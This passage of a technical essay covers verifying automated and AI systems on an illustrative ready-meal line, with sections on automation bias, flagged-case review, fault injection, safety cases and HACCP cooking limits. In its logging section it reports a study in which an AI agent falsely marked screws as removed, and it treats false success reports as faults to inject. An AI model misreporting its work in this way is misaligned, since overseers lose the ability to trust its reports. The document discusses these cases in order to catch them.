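Many of the studies that found strong automation bias used online workers with little reason to care about the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own field. Other studies of such experts did find bias, but much less of it.

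The evidence closest to production-line conditions comes from a Siemens factory in Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), 48 factory workers each judged 200 images of circuit boards. All of them saw a quality score from an AI system, and about half also saw a heatmap marking the suspicious part of the board.

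| | Defects found | Wrong AI predictions overruled | Correct AI predictions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 92.9% | – | – |
| Worker with score only | 82.0% | 86.4% | 93.5% |
| Worker with score and heatmap | 93.0% | 96.9% | 98.6% |

When the workers had only the score to go on, they made the system's results worse. They overruled most of the AI system's mistakes, but its published accuracy works out to only about five wrong predictions in 200. They also trusted it too little, rejecting 6.5% of its correct predictions, or about 13 images each.

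The heatmap helped because workers could check the marked spot at a glance. It did not slow them down, since workers in both groups took about five seconds an image. But even with the heatmap, they found hardly any more defects than the AI system did alone. The workers also had little chance to get bored, because 14% of the boards were defective, far more than most lines produce.

In the same paper's second experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions on X-rays. They found 90.4% of the lesions with or without a heatmap, while the AI system alone found 71.4%. Human checks add more when the detector is mediocre than when it is excellent. The heatmap did not help the radiologists overrule wrong predictions, and they overruled a slightly smaller share with it (50.8%) than without it (57.7%). *Trusting the Tool* offers a possible reason, citing research in which explanations reduce over-reliance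 when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. A missing component on a circuit board is presumably easier to confirm than a faint shadow on a lung.

### The workload of flagged cases

People cannot examine every item, so factories usually have a machine check first and call a person for the doubtful ones. *Managing human-AI collaborations within Industry 5.0 scenarios via knowledge graphs* describes an injection-moulding line that works this way. A vision system checks each part, and the line calls an operator to recheck any part the system rejects or classifies with low confidence.

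Suppose an automatic check on the ready-meal line flags 2% of trays and a reviewer spends one minute on each flagged tray (all figures for this line are illustrative). The reviewer then gets 24 flags an hour, which take 24 minutes to review. If the check flags 10% instead, the reviewer gets 120 flags an hour, which take two hours to review, so the backlog grows all day.

If one tray in 1,000 is really wrong, which is 1.2 an hour, and the check catches 90% of these, only about 1.1 of the 24 flags are real, or 4.5%. The other 23 are good trays. A reviewer who presses "approve" every time will be right more than 95% of the time, and after an eight-hour shift of this, most people learn to press it without looking. Human-factors researchers use the term *disuse* for ignoring a warning system because of its false alarms.

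Reviewing flagged trays is still easier than scanning the whole line. Flagging raises the share of wrong trays the reviewer sees from 0.1% to 4.5%, which is above the range where the game players found so few faults.

A person who sees only flagged trays can lower the catch rate but can't raise it, because the trays that the check missed never reach them. If the reviewer recognises 80% of the real faults, the check and the reviewer together catch 72% of wrong trays instead of 90%, and the reviewer releases a wrong tray about once every five hours. In return, the factory saves up to 23 good meals an hour, worth €92 at €4 each. That saving may justify releasing some trays with crooked labels, but it doesn't justify releasing undercooked chicken. When checking for undercooked chicken, the factory should throw away every flagged tray or test it again with an instrument.

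A second automatic test can also reduce the number of flags a person has to review. If it uses different evidence, catches 95% of the real faults and gives a false alarm on 10% of the good trays, the reviewer gets about three cases an hour instead of 24, and nearly a third of those are real faults. However, the reviewer never sees the 5% of real faults that the second test misses.

Faults come in runs. A misaligned camera could get 200 trays flagged in ten minutes, and those would take more than three hours to review. The reviewer should check the camera instead of going through every tray, and a simple rule can prompt this, such as stopping the line after five flags in a row.

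Some factories add a few random unflagged trays to the reviewer's pile to find out what the check misses. Like probing one tray in twenty, this finds lasting faults but few isolated ones. A reviewer who gets six of these trays an hour would get a wrong one about once every 1,600 hours.

### When a machine should act, ask or refuse

A machine can also ask a person a question before it acts. Each question takes the operator's time, and too many lead to the same weary approval as too many flags. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) derives when the machine should ask from how bad each kind of mistake would be.

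CATWAY is a gate for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. An instruction may be clear, ambiguous, infeasible (the robot lacks something it needs) or unsafe. The gate can execute it, ask about it or refuse it, and each combination has a cost:

| | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

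The numbers express an operator's priorities and are not measurements. The gate estimates how likely each of the four conditions is, works out the expected cost of each response, and picks the cheapest. For an instruction that is 90% likely to be clear and 10% likely to be unsafe:

- Executing costs 0.1 × 20 = 2.
- Asking costs 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1.
- Refusing costs 0.9 × 4 = 3.6.

So the robot asks. When the only doubt is between clear and unsafe, it executes if the instruction is more than 18/19 (about 95%) likely to be clear, refuses below 40%, and asks in between. With all four conditions in play, it executes only if

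p(clear) > 5 p(ambiguous) + 2 p(infeasible) + 18 p(unsafe).

To estimate the four probabilities, CATWAY has a language model classify the instruction ten times and then rate its ambiguity, infeasibility and risk once. A statistical formula, fitted to 432 labelled household instructions, turns these eleven answers into the probabilities. The ten votes alone were not enough, because they were often unanimous. For two of the six model set-ups, a gate that relied on votes alone never executed a clear instruction.

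Derner tested the gate on 441 other household instructions and then, without refitting it, on instructions for a production cell, a delivery robot and a smart home. On the household set, the gate's average cost per instruction was 0.28. A model that decided directly averaged 0.57 to 0.83, whether or not its prompt stated the costs. The gate executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the household, production-cell and delivery-robot tests. But it asked a question about 29% of the household instructions and executed only 72% of the clear ones, while a model with a plain prompt executed 92%.

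The gate had a smaller advantage outside the household set. On the production cell and delivery robot together, a simpler rule applied to the ten votes had almost the same cost as the gate (0.053 against 0.052) and also executed nothing unsafe. The test was entirely in text, with small models and scripted "operator" replies, and no robot moved. So the cost rule is the part most worth copying, more than this way of estimating the probabilities.

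The rule also shows that a robot should ask less and refuse more when the people answering tend to confirm unsafe instructions. The penalty of 2 for asking about an unsafe instruction is 1 for the question plus 1 for the one-in-20 chance that the person confirms it and the robot carries it out, which has a penalty of 20. If tired operators confirmed one unsafe instruction in four, the penalty for asking would rise to 1 + 20/4 = 6. The robot should then refuse whenever the instruction is less than 67% likely to be clear, instead of 40%.

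Even at its best, a gate like this suits a robot that gets varied new instructions. On a line that issues 1,200 similar, clear commands an hour, stopping 28% of them would mean 336 interruptions an hour.

### What a reviewer needs

Like a second automatic check, a human check needs evidence that the first machine did not produce, so the reviewer should be able to probe a doubtful portion or cut it open. Reviewers are also less likely to over-rely on the machine if they decide before seeing its answer, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. That is hard to arrange when reviewers receive only flagged trays, because they know the machine flagged each one, but mixing in some good trays hides this.

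The reviewer also needs enough time. A flagged tray should leave the belt and wait, since 20 more trays go past during a one-minute review. See and colleagues report that inspectors miss defects when they have too little time and start finding defects that aren't there when they have too much. The factory has to measure how much time is right for its own product.

Reviewers also need the authority to stop the line without asking anyone, and they shouldn't be penalized for unnecessary stops. A bonus for output can deter them from using that authority. The check also shouldn't bring anyone within reach of the machine, as it did for the man killed at Goseong while testing a sensor. The line can push flagged trays out to a bench beyond the fence, and a technician can read most sensors from a screen. Giving reviewers this authority and keeping them at a distance are both inexpensive, but none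 of the experiments above tested either measure. The argument for distance rests on deaths like the one at Goseong, and the argument for authority is mostly common sense.

### Does the person mainly absorb the blame?

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Such a person protects the system and its makers, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver. The reviewer who gets 24 flags an hour could easily become one. Their name is on the record of the one bad tray they approved, which omits the hundreds of false alarms before it.

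There is evidence that a nominal human decision can add very little. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which people judged pretrial case files with and without a computer's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and they anchored on it. If a factory can show only that somebody pressed "approve", it has identified who to blame but has not shown that the tray was safe.

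Every automatic check looks for something an engineer thought of. A person may notice a smell of burning plastic, or that the chicken has arrived in a different cut, when no sensor on the line measures either. This ability to notice unanticipated problems is the best reason to keep people involved, but it is also the least tested. The inspectors, radiologists and game players in these studies had all been told in advance what faults to look for. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) warns that people may miss unexpected hazards, because an AI system with a narrow task doesn't report them and a person who trusts the system is then less likely to notice them.

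The objection about blame therefore holds for people who approve or watch at the machine's pace, and a factory shouldn't count them as a safety measure unless it has measured what they catch. The objection is much weaker for people who investigate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives a fair test for responsibility, which is whether the behaviour traces back to a person who understood the system and could influence it. An engineer passes that test when they spend an afternoon investigating one undercooked portion, with the camera image, the probe record and the authority to change the cook program.

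People are also most likely to find a fault nobody foresaw during that afternoon. They can compare records from different machines, ask the night shift what happened, and follow up on something that merely looks odd. If three flagged trays in a week hold folded portions, the investigator can add a rule about folds, which the automatic gate will then apply to every tray.

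## Testing the whole chain and repeating the tests after a change

A new rule about folded portions is also a change to the line and can cause trouble at another machine. Suppose the gate pushes folded portions onto a bench with room for 20 trays (all figures for this line are illustrative), and a delivery of badly cut chicken fills the bench in ten minutes. The gate correctly stops the belt because it has nowhere to put the next folded portion. But the same belt carries cooked portions away from the oven, and these stand warm until somebody clears the bench. If that takes a few hours, bacteria can grow on them.

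The gate, the belt and the oven have all met their specifications. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call this a *system failure*, in which parts that work correctly interact in a way nobody anticipated. They count the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the CrowdStrike software outage among their examples. Testing each machine again on its own would not find the problem, so engineers also test the chain, in four stages:

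1. Send deliberately wrong outputs across each handoff.
2. Run the whole chain in simulation, with the simulated machines responding to each other.
3. Run the real line at reduced speed, under supervision.
4. Run it at full speed, and keep counting failures.

### Wrong outputs on purpose

*Fault injection* means introducing a known fault to see how the rest of the system responds. On the ready-meal line, a small program between the vision computer and the oven can delay, repeat or alter messages without changing either machine. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes similar injectors for software agents, which also log each fault they introduce in a separate record. Engineers need this record to work out later which faults the checks missed.

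Unplugging a cable is the easiest test, but it may also be the least informative. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) injected faults into messages between language-model agents working on web, office and programming tasks, and ran the same tasks without faults for comparison. Of the 15,882 faults that reached a receiver, 80.2% ended in a failed task. When a message missed its deadline or never arrived at the final handoff, every failure with a complete record gave an immediate sign. When a message arrived with part of its content missing, 76.2% of the failures gave no immediate sign. These were all text tasks, but an oven that receives a well-formed message with a wrong number has much the same problem.

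A fault that does no harm at one handoff can also make the task fail at another. In one set of 110 runs, Zhou and colleagues removed an observation halfway through the task. The agents got another observation in 82 runs and succeeded in 74 of those. The other 28 runs all failed. When the researchers removed the evidence at the final handoff instead, all 110 runs failed. Engineers therefore have to test each fault at every handoff where it could occur.

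Some injected faults should look plausible. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) tests these separately from faults such as timeouts and malformed outputs, because a plausible wrong answer raises no ordinary error. On the ready-meal line, a 30 mm portion misread as 21 mm would pass every check on the message, so injecting this fault tests whether the temperature probe, as the last defence, catches it.

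A false report of success is another useful fault to test. The robot tests in *BT-Agent* (Hübel, Lilja and colleagues, 2026) include a robot that reports reaching a viewpoint when it is at the wrong one. The packing robot could similarly report a label that never left the printer. If the warehouse robot accepts such a tray, the engineer should find out whether the robot had any evidence against the report before it acted. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found 44 runs in which a software agent relied on false information and also received evidence against it at some point. In 27 of them, the evidence arrived only after the agent had first used the information. The factory needs to move a sensor if the evidence comes too late, or repair the check if the machine ignores evidence that comes in time.

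There are far too many possible faults to inject them all. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests using STPA to choose where to inject them. In earlier work on self-driving cars, *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) used a learned model to pick the situations and faults most likely to be dangerous. This method found 561 safety-critical faults in under four hours, while several weeks of random injection found none.

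*From Logs to Faults* (2026) points out that later stages sometimes make an injected fault harmless. If the vision model reads a thin portion as thick, the oven overcooks it and nobody falls ill, even though no check caught the error. When scoring the tests, engineers should therefore count a fault as caught only if a check flagged it, and leave out faults that never reached the receiver. They also have to count every test portion out and back in, so that none reaches a customer.

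### From simulation to full speed

A closed-loop simulation feeds each machine's actions back to the others as new sensor readings. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this for generated PLC programs. Simulating a few hours of badly cut chicken would show the bench filling up and the belt stopping, but only if the model includes the size of the bench.

Simulations can be wrong in ways that are hard to see. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, 2026), an AI agent built simulation models of factory systems, and 93 of 108 attempts produced a valid model. The other 15 models ran normally but gave wrong answers. Only comparison with independent reference models revealed all of these errors, and a similar comparison exposed a mistake in a published model built by human experts. A factory can compare its simulation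 with a few recorded hours of the real line, including an hour when something went wrong.

Programs tend to perform better in simulation than on real machines, even when the simulation is good. Li and colleagues describe robot programs that succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials and 62 of 80 real ones. In a worse case, a controller for robotic endoscopy looked sound when researchers replayed recorded data, but all 16 physical attempts ended in an emergency stop.

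The real line therefore starts slowly. If a supervisor takes one second to press the stop button, a warehouse robot moving at half speed (0.75 m/s) travels about 0.94 m before it stops, compared with 2.25 m at full speed. The line makes 600 trays an hour, or one every six seconds, so a single probe can test every portion. The factory holds all of these meals until someone has reviewed the results.

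Running slowly also hides some faults. A vision computer that keeps up with 600 trays an hour may fall behind at 1,200, and the bench for folded portions takes twice as long to fill at the lower speed. Engineers should repeat the timing-fault tests at full speed before any of those meals go on sale.

### What a run without failures proves

Suppose the line makes n trays without a failure. If the true failure rate is p and the trays are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Drug-safety researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial had, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. For industry, the standards body ASTM publishes a standard practice for samples with no defects, E2334 (2023).

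To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the line needs about 30,000 trays without a failure, which it can make in 25 hours. If one tray fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trays tested, so the line needs about 47,000 trays in total.

At 1,200 trays an hour, even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means an undercooked meal about every eight hours. Showing a rate below one in a million would take 3 million trays, or 104 days of continuous production. The test also has to recognise failures. If the probe catches only 90% of undercooked portions, showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 33,000 trays instead of 30,000, assuming the 90% figure is right.

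The larger problem is that a day's trays resemble each other, since they may all come from one delivery and pass under the same clean lens. If one tray in 5,000 holds a folded portion, the 30,000 trays include only six. Even if all six come out properly cooked, the line could still fail on as many as 39% of folded portions. Lowering that figure would require testing more folded portions, which staff could fold by hand in an afternoon, rather than thousands more flat ones. Simulated runs can also be too similar. Li and colleagues note that repeating a deterministic simulation from the same starting point reproduces the result and adds no new sample, so 30,000 such repeats count as one run.

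A similar calculation applies to the checks. If they catch 97 of 100 injected faults, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is about 91.5% to 99.4%, using the exact binomial method in the statistics handbook from NIST, the US measurement institute. With 12 wrong cook programs an hour, about one undercooked portion would get through every hour at the lower end of that interval, and about one every 14 hours at the upper end. Catching 970 of 1,000 would narrow the interval to about 95.7% to 98.0%. Both intervals apply only to the kinds of fault that were injected.

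Testing alone cannot establish the very low failure rates that aviation requires. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that showing a rate of one failure in a billion hours would take about 115,000 years of testing. With no other information, n failure-free hours give only even odds of another n. If engineers are already highly confident from examining the design that it has no faults, the same n hours can support a prediction of about 10n failure-free hours. Bloomfield and Rushby don't think anyone can currently examine a learned model that thoroughly, so engineers can make the longer prediction for a light beam or a safety controller, but hardly for the vision model.

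They also describe a gradual start, in which a few systems go into service first and more follow if the record so far justifies it. The ready-meal factory could begin with one shift a day. The first customers then bear more risk than later ones, which is acceptable only if the risk is low at the start.

### Changes that reopen the tests

All this evidence describes the line as it was during the tests. The table lists the minimum that each change requires on the illustrative line.

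| Change | What may no longer hold | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | The 3 mm error limit | Measured portions and stored images through the new model; wrong readings at the oven; reduced speed |
| New product | The cook program, portion shape and allergen label | Food safety validation, then all four stages |
| Moved camera | Thickness readings and the match between image and tray | Blocks of known thickness; wrong and swapped readings |
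| New limits | Stored approvals, the false-alarm rate and the space for held trays | Values just inside and outside each limit; simulation of the extra held trays |
| A new supplier's machine | Units, timing and behaviour after a stop | Every fault at each handoff it shares, then the other three stages |

Contracts keep this work manageable because the engineer doesn't have to revalidate the oven's cook program if a new vision model still meets the old one's contract. The engineer does have to check that it meets the contract, since a model that is better on average can still make new mistakes, such as misreading a dark marinade that the old model handled well. The engineer can run both models on the same portions for a week while only the old one controls the oven. Li and colleagues also describe robot systems that keep a revised program only if it passes a suite of practice tasks.

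The 30,000 clean trays are part of the old model's record. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) mentions statistical methods that give a replacement some credit for its predecessor's record when there is evidence that the replacement is an improvement. Without that evidence, the new model's count of clean trays starts at zero.

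Some changes happen without anyone on the line choosing them, such as the overnight software updates to Samsung's refrigerators. An interlock can keep the line from starting if any software version or limit differs from the last tested set. It won't detect grease building up on a lens or a chicken supplier's new cutting machine, but a few test portions at the start of each shift may catch those.

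### Records that connect the machines

When a customer reports an undercooked meal, an engineer has to follow one tray back through four machines, and then find every other tray with the same fault. For each tray, the log needs:

- the tray number and the time of each step, from clocks that agree. With a tray every three seconds, a clock that is three seconds out assigns each event to the neighbouring tray.
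- the camera image, the reading with its unit, and the version of the model
- the cook program that the oven received, and the temperatures it measured
- the result of each gate, and the limit that applied at the time
- the name of anyone who approved, overrode, stopped or restarted something, with the reason

The log needs separate entries for commands and measurements. Li and colleagues describe an AI agent that dismantled car batteries with a robot. In 11 of its 13 failures in one set of tests, the agent marked screws as removed when they were still in place. A log of only the agent's reports would not have shown those 11 failures.

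Bloomfield and Rushby say that logging may itself be a critical function, because investigators depend on it after a failure. They give the example of Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, whose failures were very hard to demonstrate conclusively. A simple way to test the log is to have one engineer inject a fault and record it, then have another, who doesn't know what the fault was, try to identify it from the log alone. The second engineer's answer is then compared with the record.

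### Rehearsing a disagreement

An operator will eventually think a portion looks raw after the probe has passed it. The factory should decide in advance how to handle this, and should follow the more cautious judgment until there is new evidence. The operator stops the release of trays, and someone cuts the portion open or measures it with a different thermometer, because a second reading from the same probe would not settle the disagreement.

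The opposite disagreement arises when a gate keeps rejecting trays and an experienced operator is sure the sensor is faulty. This is harder to handle because it costs money. The operator may well be right, but the trays should still wait for a second measurement and a second person's agreement. No one should be able to override the light curtain that protects people from the robot, however confident they are.

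To rehearse the first case, a supervisor can place an undercooked portion on the line with a false "pass" in its record, and tell only the person who will retrieve it. The supervisor then measures how long the operator takes to stop the line, how many trays go past, and whether the operator asks for permission first. Some rehearsals should use a good portion that looks pink, so that operators also practise checking whether a portion is undercooked. A ten-minute stop loses 200 trays of production, worth about €800 at €4 each, which is a reason to combine rehearsals with planned stops.

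Anyone may stop the line, but only a few named people should be able to restart it, preferably none whose bonus depends on output. The AI system should not be able to restart it, and clearing a fault or resetting an emergency stop should not by itself start any machine. Before restarting, the named person checks at the fence that nobody is inside, accounts for every tray on the line, and discards half-cooked portions. If the cause of the stop is still unknown, the line either stays off or restarts at reduced speed with every portion probed. The warehouse robot starts first, then the packing robot, and the oven last, so that cooked food always has somewhere to go.

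### The safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Bloomfield and Rushby, who use the broader term "assurance case", divide it into claims about the system, evidence for them, and an argument that connects the two. The main claim rests on smaller claims, and each of those rests on evidence or on even smaller claims.

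For the ready-meal line, the main claim might be that undercooked chicken reaches customers no more often than an agreed limit. The smaller claims could be:

- A portion that reaches the required centre temperature for the required time is safe to eat. The evidence is laboratory validation.
- The gates hold back enough of the portions that do not reach it. The evidence is the injected faults and the measured rate at which two gates miss the same portion.
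- The first two claims stay true after changes. The evidence is the record of versions and repeated tests.

Writing out the argument shows that it does not cover properly cooked portions that stand warm on a stopped belt, because the main claim is only about undercooking. The factory needs another claim to cover time and temperature after the oven.

The usual objection is that people write safety cases to show that a system is safe, so they look for evidence that agrees with them. This happened with the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, and it failed to expose a fire hazard. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and that the work had become a paperwork exercise.

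Bloomfield and Rushby want people to challenge the argument deliberately, and want it to be strong enough that no credible new doubt would overturn it. The team writing the safety case can put beside each claim a result that would refute it, such as "two folded portions pass both gates in one week". Someone outside the team, with no stake in the opening date, can then choose the faults to inject. This doesn't work if the reviewer has no power to delay the line, or if the team writes the case after the machines are installed. The objection is therefore right about many safety cases, but it is a reason to write them earlier and let opponents test them, because a factory without one relies on the same assumptions without having them written down. If a safety case hasn't led the factory to change anything, it has probably just recorded what the team already believed.

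## Verification in food preparation

Many countries already require food companies to write part of a safety case, in the form of a plan based on *hazard analysis and critical control points* (HACCP). The plan lists the hazards in a food, the steps that control them, and the measurements that show the control is working. The international reference is Codex Alimentarius' *General Principles of Food Hygiene* (1969), a code from two United Nations agencies, revised in 2022. The US rule for meat, poultry and egg products is *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems* (1996), in the online edition of the federal regulations (eCFR).

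### Choosing a critical control point

A *critical control point* (CCP) is a step where control is essential to prevent a hazard or reduce it to a safe level. Codex Alimentarius offers four questions for finding one. A company asks them about each significant hazard at each step:

1. Can ordinary hygiene, such as cleaning, control the hazard well enough here? If so, the step is not a CCP.
2. Does this step have a specific control for the hazard? If not, the company looks at later steps.
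3. Will a later step remove the hazard or reduce it to a safe level? If so, that later step should be the CCP.
4. Can this step do so itself? If it can, it is a CCP. If not, the company has to change the step, the process or the product.

On the illustrative ready-meal line, the hazard at the camera is bacteria in the raw chicken. The oven will kill them later, so under the third question, cooking is the CCP. But Codex also treats two steps as CCPs when their controls work in combination against one hazard. The temperature probe after the oven misses 10% of undercooked portions, so the factory also relies on the thickness gate, and both steps belong in the plan as CCPs. The vision model then needs the same validation and records as the oven. If the probe missed almost no undercooked portions, the thickness gate would only save money, and the factory could remove it from the list of CCPs.

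Cooling may need to be a critical control point (CCP) too. Some bacteria form spores that survive cooking and can grow if the food cools slowly, as it would on a stopped belt.

### Limits, measurements and responses

Each CCP needs a *critical limit*, something measurable or observable that separates acceptable food from unacceptable food. For the chicken, it could be that the centre stays at 70 °C or above for two minutes. Four activities depend on this limit:

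| Activity | What it establishes | Example (illustrative line) |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | The limit, if met, controls the hazard | Laboratory results for 70 °C and two minutes |
| Monitoring | The line is meeting the limit now | A probe reading from each cooked portion |
| Corrective action | Unsafe food stays off the market and the cause is gone | Holding the portions and replacing a heating element |
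| Verification | The whole arrangement works as intended | Calibrating the probe and reviewing its records |

HACCP uses "monitoring" and "verification" more narrowly than the earlier sections did. Monitoring means taking planned measurements, whether or not the instrument can stop a machine. Verification means the checks made in addition to monitoring. A probe reading that counted as verification in earlier sections is therefore monitoring in a HACCP plan.

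Some requirements of the US meat rule suit automated lines well. The eCFR text requires records to contain the actual times and temperatures, so an entry of "pass" alone is not enough. Before shipping a product, the factory must have its records reviewed, where practicable by someone who did not produce them. If software writes the log, it would make sense not to let the same software approve it.

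After a failure, the rule also requires the factory to find and remove the cause, bring the CCP back under control, and take steps to prevent a recurrence, so throwing away one raw portion isn't enough. If the plan doesn't cover the failure, the factory must hold the affected food and have a trained person decide whether the plan needs to change.

### The lethality calculation

At a constant temperature, heat kills roughly the same fraction of the surviving bacteria in each minute. The *D-value* is the time needed at a given temperature to reduce their number tenfold. The *z-value* is the change in temperature that alters the D-value tenfold. If the D-value is known at one temperature, the value at another is:

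D(T) = D(ref) × 10^((T(ref) − T)/z)

Two minutes at 70 °C is a common official standard for killing *Listeria monocytogenes*, a dangerous bacterium that can grow in a refrigerator. NSW Food Authority's *Use of in-pack pasteurisation to reduce the risk of Listeria contamination* (2019), a guide for meat companies in the Australian state of New South Wales, lists this combination as a 6D process. Six tenfold reductions turn a million bacteria into one, so the D-value at 70 °C is 20 seconds. MPI, New Zealand's Ministry for Primary Industries, uses a z-value of 7.5 °C. At 68 °C:

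- The D-value is 20 × 10^(2/7.5) = 20 × 1.85, or about 37 seconds.
- Six tenfold reductions take 6 × 37 = 222 seconds, or about 3.7 minutes.

The NSW table gives 3 minutes 41 seconds, which agrees. The table comes from a report by MLA, the Australian meat-industry body, which calculated the times in the same way from a D-value at one temperature.

The calculation also shows that heating kills far fewer bacteria at lower temperatures. If the centre of a portion is held at 60 °C for two minutes instead of 70 °C, the reduction is only 0.28D, and slightly more than half of the bacteria survive. A full 6D process at 60 °C would take about 43 minutes.

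A portion's temperature changes as it warms and cools, so software can count each minute at temperature T as 10^((T − 70)/7.5) minutes at 70 °C and add these up. If the portion's centre spends one minute each at 66, 68, 70 and 68 °C, those minutes count as 0.29, 0.54, 1 and 0.54. The total is about 2.4, so the portion meets the two-minute standard although it was at 70 °C for only one minute.

The result depends on the z-value, especially at temperatures far from 70 °C. With a z-value of 6.25 °C, the time needed at 60 °C rises from 43 minutes to about 80. An AI system that moves to low-temperature cooking therefore relies much more on the z-value than one that stays near 70 °C.

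The limit of two minutes at 70 °C may also be slightly too low. MPI reports that, in an analysis of 1,384 newer values for raw meat, a 6D process for *Listeria* takes 2.4 minutes at that temperature. By those figures, two minutes gives 5D and leaves ten times as many survivors as intended. How much this matters depends on how many bacteria the raw chicken carries, and only a new validation would show whether the limit is too low.

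### Why the core temperature is stronger evidence

The temperature at the centre of a portion shows what happened to it much more directly than the oven's choice of program, which shows only what should have happened. A core reading can reveal a misread thickness, a frozen middle or a failed heating element, as well as faults that nobody listed in advance.

The temperature has to be measured where the food heats most slowly. In a written answer recorded in Hansard (1989), the UK health secretary, Kenneth Clarke, said the research called for two minutes at 70 °C "at the slowest heating point of the food". A robot that probes the same spot on every tray will miss that point in an unusually shaped portion. The NSW Food Authority also warns that overlapping or touching pieces can have cold spots.

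The NSW Food Authority accepts a surface reading from an infra-red thermometer when a factory reheats a whole cooked ham in its pack, because the concern is *Listeria* on the outside of the meat. For diced or sliced meat, the Authority requires a core measurement. A thermal camera above the ready-meal line would measure only the surface of the chicken, regardless of how many images its software was trained on.

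If a thermometer probe reads 1 °C too high, a portion that reads 70 °C is really at 69 °C. Two minutes at that temperature gives a reduction of about 4.4D instead of 6D, which leaves nearly 40 times as many surviving bacteria. This is why both Codex and the US meat rule count calibration as part of verification.

A less obvious problem is that the probe on the illustrative line takes only five seconds, so a reading of 71 °C shows that the centre reached 71 °C but not that it stayed hot for two minutes. By the formula above, five seconds is enough on its own only at about 80.4 °C, which may dry out the chicken. Alternatively, the factory can leave recording probes inside test portions and show that any portion leaving the oven at, say, 75 °C has already had the required heating. It can then use 75 °C as its limit for the quick reading, as long as portions heat and cool as they did in the tests.

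AFDO's *Establishing or Verifying Heat Process for RTE Seafoods* (2026), guidance from an association of US food officials on ready-to-eat seafood, also has the processor study the heat process first and then base the critical limits and monitoring on the results.

### When an AI system sets the cook program

Verification is least demanding when the AI system chooses from a list of programs that people have validated. A wrong choice can still undercook a portion, but the engineer knows what each program does and which portions it is for. On the illustrative line, a gate can check that the chosen program exists, has not changed and covers the measured thickness.

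If the AI system may adjust times and temperatures, the validation has to cover the whole range of adjustments, including the worst combinations, such as the shortest time at the lowest temperature. If the system may invent programs, each one is a new process that needs its own evidence before the factory sells the food. The core probe still helps, but it would be the only remaining check based on much knowledge of cooking.

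The lethality formula can mislead such a system because it applies to temperatures inside the food, whereas the program sets the temperature of the oven. The formula's z-value describes how bacteria die and doesn't account for how fast heat travels through chicken. An AI system that applied a z-value of 7.5 °C to the oven could calculate that lowering it from 180 °C to 172.5 °C requires ten times the cooking time, which is absurd. It could also calculate that raising the oven to 187.5 °C allows a tenth of the time, which is dangerous.

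A slow drift is harder to spot than an absurd program. Suppose the factory lets the AI system shorten programs to keep the chicken juicy, and the portions' peak core temperatures are normally distributed with a mean of 75 °C and a standard deviation of 1.5 °C (illustrative figures). About one portion every two hours then stays below 70 °C. If the mean falls to 72 °C, about 109 portions an hour stay below 70 °C.

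The probe may still catch 90% of undercooked portions, but the producer now sends it 200 times as many, so the number that get past it rises from one every 19 hours to 11 an hour. The real figure could be higher, since most of these portions are only slightly too cool and harder to tell from good ones. The factory should therefore limit how far the average temperature can fall, as well as testing each portion. Codex Alimentarius similarly advises adjusting the process when readings trend towards the limit, before they reach it.

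The AI system should have no authority to change the critical limit. The eCFR meat rule allows only an individual with HACCP training to develop or modify the plan. The system can select a validated program within the plan, but lowering the critical limit from 70 °C to 68 °C modifies the plan. A trained person has to approve that change, even if the system correctly extends the time to 3.7 minutes.

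The same rule requires a company to reassess its plan at least once a year and after any change that could affect the hazard analysis. Its examples include a new source of raw materials, a different processing method and a change in production volume. The list is open-ended and doesn't mention model updates, but replacing a model that helps decide how long chicken cooks very likely counts as a change in processing.

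### Allergen labels

Cooking a meal that contains peanuts does not make it safe for someone with a peanut allergy. Undeclared allergens are among the most common reasons for food recalls in the United States, and the recalled food may be fine apart from its label.

The packing robot may put the wrong label on a tray, or it may apply the right label after a change of ingredients has made the text wrong. A camera that compares each barcode with the production order can catch only the first error. To catch outdated text, somebody has to compare it with the ingredients that went into the batch, including those in any ready-made sauce.

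A product changeover is a likely time for labelling errors. Suppose 15 trays of chicken in peanut sauce are between the filling point and the labeller when the order changes to plain chicken. If the labeller switches when the order does, all 15 trays get labels that don't list peanut. A camera that checks barcodes against the current order would pass them, because the labeller uses the same order. To prevent this, the labeller has to choose each label by tray number, or the line has to be empty before the labeller switches.

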